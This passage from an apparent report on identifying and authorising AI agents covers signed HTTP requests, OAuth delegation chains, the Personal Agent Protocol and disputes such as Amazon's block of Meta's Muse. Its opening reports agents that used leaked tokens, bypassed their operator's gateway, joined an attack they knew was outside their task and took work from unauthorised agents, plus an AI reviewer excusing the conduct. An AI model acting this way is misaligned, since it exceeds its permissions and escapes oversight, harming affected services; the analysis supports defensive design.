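Signed requests might have helped in an earlier episode. On May 26, in unrelated research work, OpenAI's agents found six leaked Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository there. The requests went through a web gateway that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected with the July attack. If the gateway had signed each request, Hugging Face would have received a private user's token together with OpenAI's signature. It could have refused the requests because the two didn't match, or at least known to contact OpenAI.

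In July the agents bypassed the controlled route, so their requests would have arrived unsigned. Hugging Face could have excluded them only by refusing all unsigned traffic, which brings back the problem of telling agents from people. Signing at the gateway therefore covers only agents that misbehave while using the routes their operator controls. I suspect this is the larger group, since most agents have neither the skill nor the reason to break out, but OpenAI's two episodes are too few to establish that.

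The agents also assigned work to one another on the message board without the authority to do so. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about a tenth of the assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents' runs and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the AI model helping to review the incident suggested that the conduct was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. Those agents had no authority to approve it. In a sound delegation chain, every grant of authority traces back to a principal, here OpenAI, and an assignment from an unknown agent on a message board does not.

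A well-behaved agent could use that check to turn down such work. These agents would probably have carried on, since their transcripts show that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. The service that receives the request has to run the check, so that the agent can't decide to skip it.

For Acme and B, a requirement of this kind would mostly change who bears the loss from a mistake. Suppose Acme's agents always send signed proof of their permission, Acme has told B so, and an unsigned order for $3,200 of bearings arrives in Acme's name. B cannot tell whether the order comes from a thief or from one of Acme's own agents that has gone astray, because such an agent might not sign either. But B has good reason to refuse the order, and if it ships the bearings anyway, it will find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed Acme had authorised the order.

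## Amazon's block on Meta's shopping agent

Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched on September 8, 2026, shops at a customer's request, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Amazon still blocked it within two weeks, and much of the dispute concerned the kind of information that supplier B lacks about Acme's agent.

Muse can fill in forms, send emails and buy things with a single-use card number. It passed 5 million downloads by the end of September (Help Net Security, *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps*, 2026). Late on Sunday, September 20, its users began seeing a notice on Amazon that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the Conditions of Use they had accepted as customers. Bishop reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026).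 Amazon says it had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site.

### Amazon's complaint and Meta's reply

Amazon complained that Meta had not asked for permission, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Muse could also open account pages and past orders if its user told it to. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* quotes Amazon calling Muse an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

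Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in its HTTP requests, the messages a program sends to fetch a page or submit a form. Muse sent no such text, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. It signed in with the customer's own password, so the visit looked to Amazon like an ordinary login.

Meta replied that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta as saying that this includes passwords a user types into Muse's browser. Meta also says that Muse runs in a secure virtual machine and asks its user to confirm sensitive steps, and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves whatever Muse sends online.

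If these isolation measures work as Meta says, they protect customers' passwords much as Anthropic's Agent Proxy does. But they address only Amazon's complaint about stored logins. Amazon would still receive a correct password from a program that did not identify itself, and it can't inspect Meta's virtual machine to see how well the controls work. Customers also have some reason to question the controls, since Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* mentions that Muse once leaked a user's address online.

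Amazon identified Muse's visits without any credential, apparently by recognising patterns in its traffic, as the Infosecurity Magazine article describes. This counts against the argument of this report, because a receiving organisation can sometimes learn who runs an agent even if the agent conceals it. The method is expensive, though, and may stop working when the agent's maker changes the software. Most shops also seem unable to use it, since PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI. And traffic patterns don't show what the customer asked for.

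### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon had already taken a similar complaint to court. On November 4, 2025, it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when the agent was shopping for somebody, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The article also says that Perplexity agreed to stop in 2024 and later started again, with its agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

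In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent, Comet, off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on August 4. The anti-hacking law covers people who enter a computer without permission. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the judges thought that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon, because Comet goes there only when its user directs it to. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

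The case is not over. The appeal concerned only the temporary order, and Amazon has since filed an amended lawsuit, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*. The decision also didn't require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon blocked Muse ten days later.

If the customer is the visitor, as the appeals court reasoned, an agent's visit is legally the customer's own, at least under this statute. But the judges had both companies' accounts of how Comet works, while Amazon's servers receive only a login. The reasoning could also leave Amazon with little legal hold over the company behind an agent. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* points out that Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the shopper and not Meta. Amazon may find it easier to act against its own customer than against the company that made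 the agent.

### Banks and airlines

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said on October 13 that it blocks outside agents from operating retail customers' accounts. A spokeswoman said the bank considers it unsafe for third parties to log in with customers' credentials. Outside tools can still read some account data, but they can't send money or pay bills, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Citigroup also allows read-only access through approved connections, and the broker Charles Schwab is building something similar. Read-only access limits the damage an agent can do no matter who runs it, so a bank needs to know less about the agent before allowing it in.

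Sending money is harder because the bank needs to know what the customer permitted. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports, citing Axios, that customers had often given agents their login details and permission to use the account, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. The customer typed those instructions into another company's app, where the bank can't read them. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its own platforms, so the reports don't show how common the problem is. Liability is also unsettled. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers.

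United Airlines went further on November 11. Its new website terms require written permission for any software that searches, books or buys there with even partial autonomy, including agents that a person supervises and agent features inside a browser. United also announced that it would cancel bookings made by agents, except those made before that date. It tries to close the gap in Amazon's terms by treating the user, the agent's operator and the person the agent acts for as having accepted the agreement when an agent uses the site. United hasn't explained how it will recognise bookings that agents make through travel agencies.

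Delta Air Lines has been more willing to let agents act on customers' accounts. In October, The Verge reported that Delta didn't allow agents to book tickets, according to UA.News. By November, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*, Delta said it supported some interactions with assistants that authenticate properly, while customers remain responsible for what their assistants book. iDNES.cz's *Letenky přes AI?*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that verified assistants may complete a booking, with stricter rules for children who travel alone. Delta may have changed its policy, or the October report may have been about unverified agents.

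Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that the airline can tell when a visitor is an agent but can't identify the agent. He told his interviewer, Lisa, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is" (Shaikh, *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*). Bastian gave checking in for a flight as an example of something Delta would let Lisa do. United cites check-in as a reason for its ban, because passengers must personally declare that their bags contain no prohibited items. Both airlines answer to the same regulators, so the rules alone probably don't explain United's decision.

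### A text label in the request

In its terms, Amazon asks agents to identify themselves in the easiest way, by giving their name in a header of each HTTP request. Headers are lines of text that describe the request, and programs have long used one of them for this purpose. A website can use the name to count agents, send them to a separate page or turn them away.

But anyone can copy a label, as Chan and colleagues noted about AI systems' names. A fraudster's program could use Muse's label, and Muse can omit its own, as it did on Amazon.

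### A signed request

A cryptographic signature makes the name much harder to forge. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as a standard in 2024, specifies how to sign a web request. The IETF's Web Bot Auth work applies it to bots and agents. If the platform running Acme's agent signed its requests this way, Acme's order for $3,200 of bearings would reach B as follows.

1. The platform creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in a gateway that the agent can't read, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
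2. Acme's agent writes the order. The gateway computes a digest of it, a short code that would change if anybody altered the text.
3. The gateway chooses which parts of the request to sign, for example B's host name, the digest and the address of the public key. It adds the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
4. It arranges all this in a fixed format and signs the result with the private key.
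5. It sends the order to B with two extra headers. One lists what the signature covers, and the other contains the signature.
6. B fetches the public key from the platform's website, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.
7. B confirms that the signature hasn't expired, that it covers everything B cares about, and that the order matches its digest.

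If every check succeeds, B knows that somebody with the platform's private key signed this order for B and that nobody has changed it since. B has to check which parts the signature covers because it doesn't protect the rest. If the gateway had signed only B's host name and the time, a thief who copied the signature could attach it to a different order until it expired.

B still doesn't know whether Acme approved the order. The platform could use the same key for Acme's agent and for a fraudster who had opened an account there under Acme's name. If Muse had signed its requests, Amazon would have known that they came from Meta, which would have resolved its complaint about identification. But the signature would not have shown whether the customer had asked for one pushchair, three or none.

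The method works best for agents that run on their operator's servers, where the operator can guard the key. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer, so a determined user could extract any key that Perplexity shipped with it.

Web Bot Auth is also less settled than the signature standard it uses. An IETF working group took it up in 2025, starting from drafts whose details could still change. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI already advises merchants to configure their firewalls to recognise requests signed with Web Bot Auth, because some websites may otherwise unintentionally block purchases by its agents.

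### A delegated sign-in session

On October 6, about two weeks after Amazon's block, Meta and the customer-service AI company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy). They published draft 0.1 three days later, according to the independent tracker poppy.md (*Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)*, 2026). According to the protocol's official site, Personal Agent Protocol, a company currently either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the customer, with access to everything the customer can do.

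Under the draft, an agent first reads a file on the company's website that lists the ways to sign in and the services it can use. It can check stock or ask about returns as a guest. If a task needs the customer's account, the customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may only read the account or also make changes. The company then issues the agent its own OAuth session. According to Help Net Security, the protocol ties the session cryptographically to the agent, a form of proof of possession.

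This arrangement avoids much of the problem of trust domains because the customer states the permission on the website that will act on it, so the website doesn't have to rely on Meta's account of what the customer wants. The draft also lets customers use credentials already set up with the agent. That option seems weaker because the website has less direct contact with the customer.

Draft 0.1 offers only read-only and write access, with finer limits listed for later. A customer who wants Muse to buy a $30 toaster has to grant it write access, which has no price limit. A company could ask the customer to approve each purchase, as in the hotel booking example on the protocol's site. Descope, an identity software company, sells a product that implements the protocol and adds narrower permissions and approval by phone. Help Net Security's account of the product relies on Descope's announcement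 and doesn't show how well the product works.

The table puts the six questions to each method.

| Question | Text label | Signed request | Personal Agent Protocol session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | A name that anybody can copy | Whoever holds the key published on a known website | The company verifies the agent's identity |
| For whom does it act? | Unknown | Unknown | The customer who signed in |
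| What permission did it receive, and may it pass it on? | Unknown | Unknown | Read-only or write access, for one agent |
| Does this exact request fall within it? | Unknown | Unknown, though B can tell whether anybody altered the request | The company can stop changes in a read-only session, but needs a separate approval to check a price |
| Is the permission still in force? | Unknown | Unknown; the expiry time applies only to the signature | The company can check, because it issued the session |
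| Could a third party establish this later? | No | It could check which key signed the request, if B kept a copy and the public key | Partly, from the company's own records |

The session gives the receiving company far more than a signature does, but an auditor would have to trust that company's records instead of the platform's. If a customer denied granting write access, the company would hold most of the evidence.

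PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have already joined as design partners for the draft protocol. In a live demonstration, Muse used it to get an executive at the lender Rocket a mortgage preapproval letter from the company's AI agent. Whether large retailers that now block agents will adopt the protocol depends partly on what they stand to lose.

### Commercial reasons for blocking agents

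Amazon earns money by showing shoppers advertisements, which an agent doesn't look at. Perplexity made this point in its defence, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, including one that buys from other companies' websites. Amazon says this tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is roughly what it wants from Meta.

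Amazon's treatment of OpenAI suggests that better identification alone would not have let Muse in. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that in 2025 Amazon added two OpenAI programs by name to the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Such a rule works only on programs that give their names and choose to obey it, so an agent's maker has a reason not to identify the agent. Amazon might, however, treat an agent that buys things differently from one that only collects information.

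United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason at an event, saying "I don't want to create another middleman," according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Engadget. Airlines sell seats and baggage on their own sites and could lose some of that income if an agent handled the purchase. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and United probably wants to avoid a surge of them from AI bots, according to Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst interviewed for CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. United's ban applies even when a customer approves every step an agent takes, so proof of the customer's permission would not be enough to lift it. The agent's operator would also need United's agreement.

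The banks compete with outside agents too. JPMorgan is building a tool that moves customers' spare cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. But the banks have a stronger security case than a retailer does, because a customer can usually return a pushchair but may not be able to recover a transfer. The banks have also kept some read-only connections open, which suggests they are more concerned about losing money than about keeping agents out altogether.

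Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, by contrast, have agreed to let Muse buy from their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents. Agents account for few purchases so far. In the week of Halloween, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries, of which AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, according to Engadget, though Uber may have missed agents that signed in as the customer.

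B has fewer commercial reasons than Amazon to refuse, since it sells bearings and shows no advertisements. If B adopted the Personal Agent Protocol, Dana could sign in there and give Acme's agent write access. B would then know whose agent it was and which customer it served, but someone would still have to tell B about the $5,000. Carrier C would have no session, because Dana never signed in there.

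## Passing permission between two companies with OAuth

Dana's permission has to reach carrier C without her signing in there. OAuth, which the Personal Agent Protocol already uses, is the obvious candidate. Engineers have extended it several times for requests that pass through more than one system, and some argue that agents need little else.

### Dana gives the agent access at B

OAuth separates the authorization server, which issues tokens, from the resource server, which accepts them and carries out requests. In the simplest case, B runs both, and its ordering system is the resource server. Acme's agent is the client, OAuth's word for a program that requests access.

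1. The agent sends Dana's browser to B's authorization server, along with the agent's own ID and the permission it wants, such as `orders:create`. OAuth calls such a permission a scope.
2. Dana logs in on B's page, reads the request and approves it.
3. B's authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to B's authorization server and proves its own identity.
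5. The server returns an access token.
6. The agent attaches the token to its order, and B's ordering system checks it.

Dana never gives the agent her password. The browser carries only the code, which a thief can't use without also passing the identity check in step 4. In step 6, the ordering system can either read a signed token itself or check with the authorization server whether the token is still valid.

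*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft known as AIMS ("agent identity management system"), recommends this flow for any agent that acts for a user. In the tokens it describes, one field identifies the user and another identifies the agent, so B can tell the two apart.

B both issues and accepts the token, so it doesn't have to rely on another company's claims. But `orders:create` contains no dollar figure. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 OAuth extension, lets a client request a structured permission with fields such as an amount. B would have to define those fields, and Dana would have to approve the $5,000 limit on B's page.

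### What stolen tokens allowed in the Salesloft Drift breach

OAuth access tokens are usually bearer tokens, and a theft in August 2025 showed the risk. Salesloft's Drift, a chat agent for company websites, connects to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support records. Each customer had approved the connection through OAuth, and Drift held the resulting tokens. Intruders got into Drift's cloud systems and copied the tokens.

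From August 8 until at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The thieves searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys that could let them into other systems. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

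Strong passwords and two-factor login didn't protect the customers, because a token is used after the login has already happened. Salesforce received valid tokens for an application its customers had approved, and nothing in the tokens showed that somebody else was presenting them. The damage spread widely because one company held tokens for hundreds of others. Any platform that stores credentials for many customers' agents is a similar target, even if it hides those credentials from the agents.

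Mutual TLS is one of OAuth's two standard ways to require proof of possession. The client and server both present certificates when they open an encrypted connection, and the server accepts a token only if it is bound to the client's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues point out that this can fail when a proxy or load balancer ends the connection and opens a new one.

The other method, called DPoP, uses a signature on each request rather than relying on the connection. The agent signs the request's address and time, as in the proof of possession described earlier, along with a digest of the token and a unique number. The receiving server can refuse a request if it has already received that number.

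Either method would have helped Drift's customers only if Drift had kept the keys apart from the tokens, because an intruder could have copied keys stored in the same place. Secure hardware can stop a key from leaving the machine, although somebody who controls that machine may still be able to use it. With such hardware, the thieves would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them.

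### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Dana signs in to Acme's purchasing agent and asks it to check the parts budget. The agent needs a token for the finance system. It could forward the token from Dana's login, but the finance system would then hold a token that also works elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a safer method, in which the agent sends its existing token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the finance system. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

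The agent's request includes a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the agent. With a subject token alone, the result is impersonation: the new token identifies only Dana, and the finance system can't tell the agent from her. If the agent sends both, the server can issue a token that identifies both, which the standard calls delegation. Such a token might contain these fields:

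```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.acme.example",
  "sub": "dana@acme.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent@acme.example" },
  "scope": "budget:read",
  "exp": 1791281400
}
```

The issuer is Acme's authorization server, and the audience is the finance system. The subject (`sub`) is Dana, and the actor (`act`) is the agent working for her. The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

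If the finance system then needs a file from Acme's archive, it can exchange this token for another. The finance system becomes the actor in the new token, and the purchasing agent moves one level down, inside the finance system's `act` entry. Each further exchange adds a level to this history of actors.

The archive may not use that history to decide whether to release the file. Jones and colleagues require a recipient to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". The archive can log that the purchasing agent started the request, but it can't use its distrust of that agent as a reason to withhold the file. The rule makes sense inside Acme, where one authorization server handled each exchange and could have refused any of them. It is more awkward for carrier C, which might care a great deal about who started the chain.

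A token can also include a `may_act` field, which identifies a party entitled to act for the subject. Acme could use it to record that B's agent may act for Dana, which helps show whether she allowed a hand-off. But the field only identifies a party. The standard excludes expiry times from it, and it cannot record a $400 limit.

The standard also leaves some important matters to whoever runs the servers. Exchanging a token doesn't cancel it, and cancelling it later doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. The authorization server's policy determines whether the new token has narrower permissions. Jones and colleagues don't specify which parties must trust each other, so two companies can use the standard, but they have to arrange that trust themselves.

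### From Acme to B

B's ordering system has no reason to accept a token from Acme's authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, get round this by having the two companies' authorization servers deal with each other. The IETF is preparing their specification for publication. Acme's order for $3,200 of bearings would go through these steps:

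1. Acme's agent asks Acme's authorization server to exchange its token for a grant addressed to B's authorization server.
2. Acme's server checks its own rules and issues the grant, a short signed statement about Dana and the permission.
3. The agent sends the grant to B's authorization server.
4. B's server verifies Acme's signature, applies B's rules and issues an access token of its own.
5. The agent sends the order to B's ordering system with B's token.

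The ordering system accepts the token because B's own server issued it, so the system's programmers don't need to know anything about Acme. B's authorization server accepts the grant because somebody at B has already registered Acme's server as a trusted issuer. The grant can identify Dana, which the AWS token did not. If the two companies have agreed on fields for them, it can also include the $5,000 limit and the Friday deadline.

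Cross App Access applies the same idea to companies that share a login provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes it as a way to use a provider that the receiving service already trusts for staff logins. Suppose Acme's employees log in to B's website through Acme's login provider. When Dana logs in to the agent, the provider issues a signed statement of who she is. The agent trades that statement for a grant, which B's authorization server accepts because it already relies on the provider to log Dana in. According to Kasselman and colleagues, she doesn't have to log in again.

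Cross App Access also gives Acme more control, because the provider that handles logins for both applications issues each grant, and Acme's administrators can refuse it there. In an earlier version of the same draft, Parecki and colleagues explain that this provider cannot see an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications. The Drift connections appear to have been ordinary ones, so customers would have had to look in Salesforce to find them.

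Cross App Access suits office software that a company buys for its staff, and Kasselman and colleagues expect it to be used there. A bearings supplier with its own customer accounts may not accept Acme's login provider, in which case it would need the more general method.

### Inside B

B's ordering system may pass the order to separate programs for pricing, stock and invoicing. If they all pass the same access token around, it could end up in a log file or crash report. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who found it there could start a new transaction or raise the amount.

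A transaction token reduces this risk. One of B's systems exchanges the access token for a short-lived token containing the details of a single order, such as the $3,200 price, information about the caller, and a unique transaction number. B's other programs accept this token only for that order, so a thief can't use it to place a different order or change the amount.

Transaction tokens come closest to addressing the fourth of the six questions, whether this exact request falls within the permission, because each token is tied to one purchase. But B creates the token after the order arrives, so it preserves the order as B received it, even if Acme's agent ordered the wrong quantity.

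### From B to carrier C

B's agent now has to book a delivery for no more than $400. C rejects the token that B issued, because B meant it for B's own systems. So B's agent repeats the process: it gets a grant from B's authorization server, takes it to C's and receives an access token for C's booking system. If B's grant includes the history of the request, C's token might look like this:

```json
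{
  "iss": "https://login.carrier-c.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.carrier-c.example",
  "sub": "dana@acme.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "dispatch-agent@supplier-b.example",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent@acme.example" }
  },
  "scope": "deliveries:create"
}
```

The order has now involved four credentials, each with its own reason for acceptance.

| Credential | Who issues it | Who accepts it | Why |
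|---|---|---|---|
| Grant from Acme to B | Acme's authorization server | B's authorization server | B registered Acme as an issuer |
| Access token for ordering | B's authorization server | B's ordering system | Both belong to B |
| Grant from B to C | B's authorization server | C's authorization server | C registered B as an issuer |
| Access token for delivery | C's authorization server | C's booking system | Both belong to C |

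Each company trusts its neighbour, and C never deals with Acme. The entries for Dana and Acme's agent in C's token come from B's grant. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed add-on to OAuth, notes that a recipient who sees a chain of actors still depends on the current issuer to have preserved it faithfully. B could have left out a step or invented Acme's part in the order. If an intruder took over B's authorization server and issued a grant for $4,000, C would see a valid signature from a registered partner.

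*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that token exchange also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors from one exchange to the next. It proposes six variants, some of which disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent the actor. So even if B passes on an accurate history, C's software may be unable to read it.

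### How MCP and AIMS put the parts together

If B offered its ordering system as a tool for AI agents, it would probably use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server that uses OAuth acts as the resource server. Under the June 2025 version of the protocol, it identifies the authorization server the agent should use, and the agent gets a token for that particular MCP server. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient and may not forward the agent's token to another service. These rules stop one poorly run server from spreading a token that works across many others. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against forwarding tokens and suggest token exchange instead.

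The later version, from November 2025, recommends a new way to identify agents. An agent's developer publishes a description of it at a web address, which serves as the agent's ID. An authorization server with no record of the agent can fetch the description, so the agent doesn't have to register first. This removes some of the anonymity that South found in the older scheme, because the address belongs to somebody. But the page describes the program and doesn't include Acme's $5,000 limit.

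OAuth is optional in MCP. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, by Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, cites a 2026 measurement study that found many remote MCP servers offering tools with no authentication, and common flaws in the OAuth setups that did exist. For those servers, fixing these problems is more urgent than improving cross-company grants.

AIMS is mostly a guide to using existing standards. People at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies wrote the draft, and an IETF working group on identity for running programs has since adopted it. AIMS treats an agent as an ordinary running program that needs a unique identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a key. It advises against fixed API keys, which work for anybody who has them and tend to last a long time. Its design keeps credentials away from the language model, as Anthropic's Agent Proxy does. For access across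 companies, AIMS recommends identity chaining or a related method.

They treat human approval more strictly than most products do. If Acme's agent shows Dana an "Approve this order?" button in its own window, they don't count her click as authorization. The agent has to turn the click into an approval that the authorization server records, for example through a notification on her phone. B would then rely on the authorization server instead of the agent's report that Dana clicked.

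AIMS also covers cancellation by letting services subscribe to notices that a user has lost access or that a token has been stolen. A service that receives a notice must stop accepting the tokens concerned. If B subscribed to Acme's notices and C to B's, a cancellation on Wednesday could reach C before the delivery on Thursday, but every company in the chain would have to subscribe and pass the notice on.

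In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to start with a task in plain language, such as Acme's instruction about parts, but they don't specify how software should turn that task into scopes. They also let each company choose its own format for authorization policies. Acme and B would therefore still have to agree on how to write down a limit of $5,000 including delivery.

### Companies that have never dealt with each other

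Everything so far depends on B having registered Acme, and C having registered B. Diaconu and colleagues, several of whom work at Cisco, discuss a manufacturer whose inventory agent checks stock at many suppliers, each with its own authorization server. The agent could register with each supplier automatically, but registration would add work and wouldn't prove what permissions the manufacturer had given the agent. They propose adding a signed credential from the manufacturer to the agent's published description. Each supplier could check this credential without registering the manufacturer first.

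B still needs a reason to trust whoever signed. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, distinguishes getting an unknown company's public key from connecting that key to a real business. B can get the key automatically, for example from a website. Connecting it to a business is harder, since a fraudster can publish a key on a website with "acme" in its address. Reece concedes that companies can limit this problem but that no mechanism removes it. B can check lightly for a small order and thoroughly for a large one, and needs to check only once, since Acme can use its old key to sign a replacement.

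### A limit that C can't verify

Reece's other main objection concerns narrowing. In the Acme example, $400 has to fit within $5,000, and C cannot confirm that it does. According to Reece, token exchange leaves this check to the issuer, and a distant recipient can't repeat it from the token alone. The recipient also can't be sure that the person at the start of the chain stayed the same along the way.

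Diaconu and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a delegated task may do only what falls within four limits at once. Suppose Acme's agent may delegate up to $500 of delivery spending and grants $400 for this job, B's agent may book deliveries of up to $1,000, and C accepts bookings of up to $600 from new customers. B's agent can then spend up to $400, the lowest of the four. They also want each hand-off to leave a record that states who delegated what to whom and when it expires, and that includes a digest linking it to the previous record.

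C can apply the rule with simple arithmetic if it has all four numbers. It has its own limit, but under ordinary token exchange it would get the other three from B. To check those three, C would need records that Acme's side signed and that B can't alter.

C could ask Acme's authorization server directly. Reece objects that such calls slow agents down, fail whenever the other company's server is down, and reveal to Acme when and where its agent uses its permission. These objections matter most for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. But a delivery booking can wait a second for an answer, and Acme would probably like to know about it. The practical obstacle is that Acme has no reason to let its server answer a carrier it has never heard of.

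Avoiding the call also makes cancellation harder, as Reece acknowledges. If C relies on information it saved earlier, it may not learn that Acme has withdrawn permission. Reece proposes that C set a maximum age for that information and refuse the request if the information is older.

A person's approval at the moment of purchase is even harder to pass along. Reece wants Acme to be able to mark some actions, such as a payment above a threshold, as needing a fresh human decision, and to have that mark stay attached through every hand-off. Developers of two existing systems told Reece that they could tie an approval to one exact action but could not yet carry the requirement itself through the chain. Reece suspects that current token formats are the obstacle. This is plausible, but two reports are weak evidence, and the developers of one system hadn't tried to carry the requirement.

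Reece wrote the draft alone, works at a consulting firm, and maintains software meant to cover all ten of its requirements. Diaconu's group, whose members come from several companies including AWS, reached similar conclusions about token exchange, which makes Reece's diagnosis more credible.

Reece credits reviewers on the IETF's mailing list with pointing out that even a perfect delegation chain doesn't cover what an agent does with other credentials. Suppose Acme's agent has a proper delegation for B but also has Dana's password. B can verify the delegation when the agent presents it, but the agent can also order through Dana's account without presenting it. Isolation can close that route by keeping every other credential out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can order only through the delegation.

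With the grants in place, B and C could answer the six questions to this extent:

| Question | B, from Acme's grant | C, from B's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | Acme's server can identify it | B's server can identify B's agent |
| For whom does it act? | Dana at Acme | Dana at Acme, on B's word |
| What permission did it receive, and may it pass it on? | The scope, and any limit the two companies have agreed how to write | The scope B requested; B's word that Acme allowed the hand-off |
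| Does this exact request fall within it? | Yes, if the grant includes the limit | C can compare it only with B's figure |
| Is the permission still in force? | Until the token expires, unless Acme sends notice | The same, if B passes the notice on |
| Could a third party establish this later? | Partly, if B kept Acme's signed grant | Only that B vouched for the order |

### The case that existing standards are enough

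Kasselman and colleagues argue that many people working on agent identity are reinventing existing mechanisms and risk creating systems that don't work together. Companies have used OAuth for years, and engineers know many of its weaknesses. A new token format would need new software at Acme, B and C, and would have weaknesses of its own. Kasselman and colleagues expect their work to reveal gaps, but they would prefer to fill them by extending current standards.

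The strongest support for their position is how companies already do business. Carriers have long moved goods for customers they never met, relying on what a supplier or forwarder told them. This casts doubt on Diaconu and colleagues' claim that people rarely delegate through several organisations while agents routinely do. C has a contract with B, and if B misstates what Acme agreed to, B owes C the money. Neighbour-to-neighbour trust matches that contract, and C may not need proof from Acme.

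That works less well when C needs proof that Acme, and not just B, approved the delivery. If B goes bankrupt and C wants Acme to pay, C has a grant signed by B but nothing signed by Acme. C has the same problem if Acme's auditors ask who approved a delivery they can't account for.

Contracts also take time to set up. Registering each issuer is worthwhile for B's two hundred regular customers, and identity chaining would then handle their agents without another token format. A marketplace where agents compare thousands of suppliers and buy once from each couldn't work that way. How far the existing standards fall short depends largely on how often agents buy from companies their principals have never dealt with. C can reasonably take B's word for a $400 delivery from a supplier it already knows.

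## Signed delegation chains that outsiders can check

If carrier C didn't know B, or the delivery cost far more than $400, C would want proof from Acme itself. A signed delegation chain includes that proof in the request. Acme signs a grant listing what its agent may do, and each agent that passes on part of the job adds a smaller grant to the same token. C checks the whole chain with Acme's public key instead of asking Acme's servers.

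A capability token states what its holder may do. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a service can verify a chain of these tokens by checking that each grant only tightens the limits of the one before. Under OAuth token exchange, C had to leave that comparison to the companies that issued the tokens.

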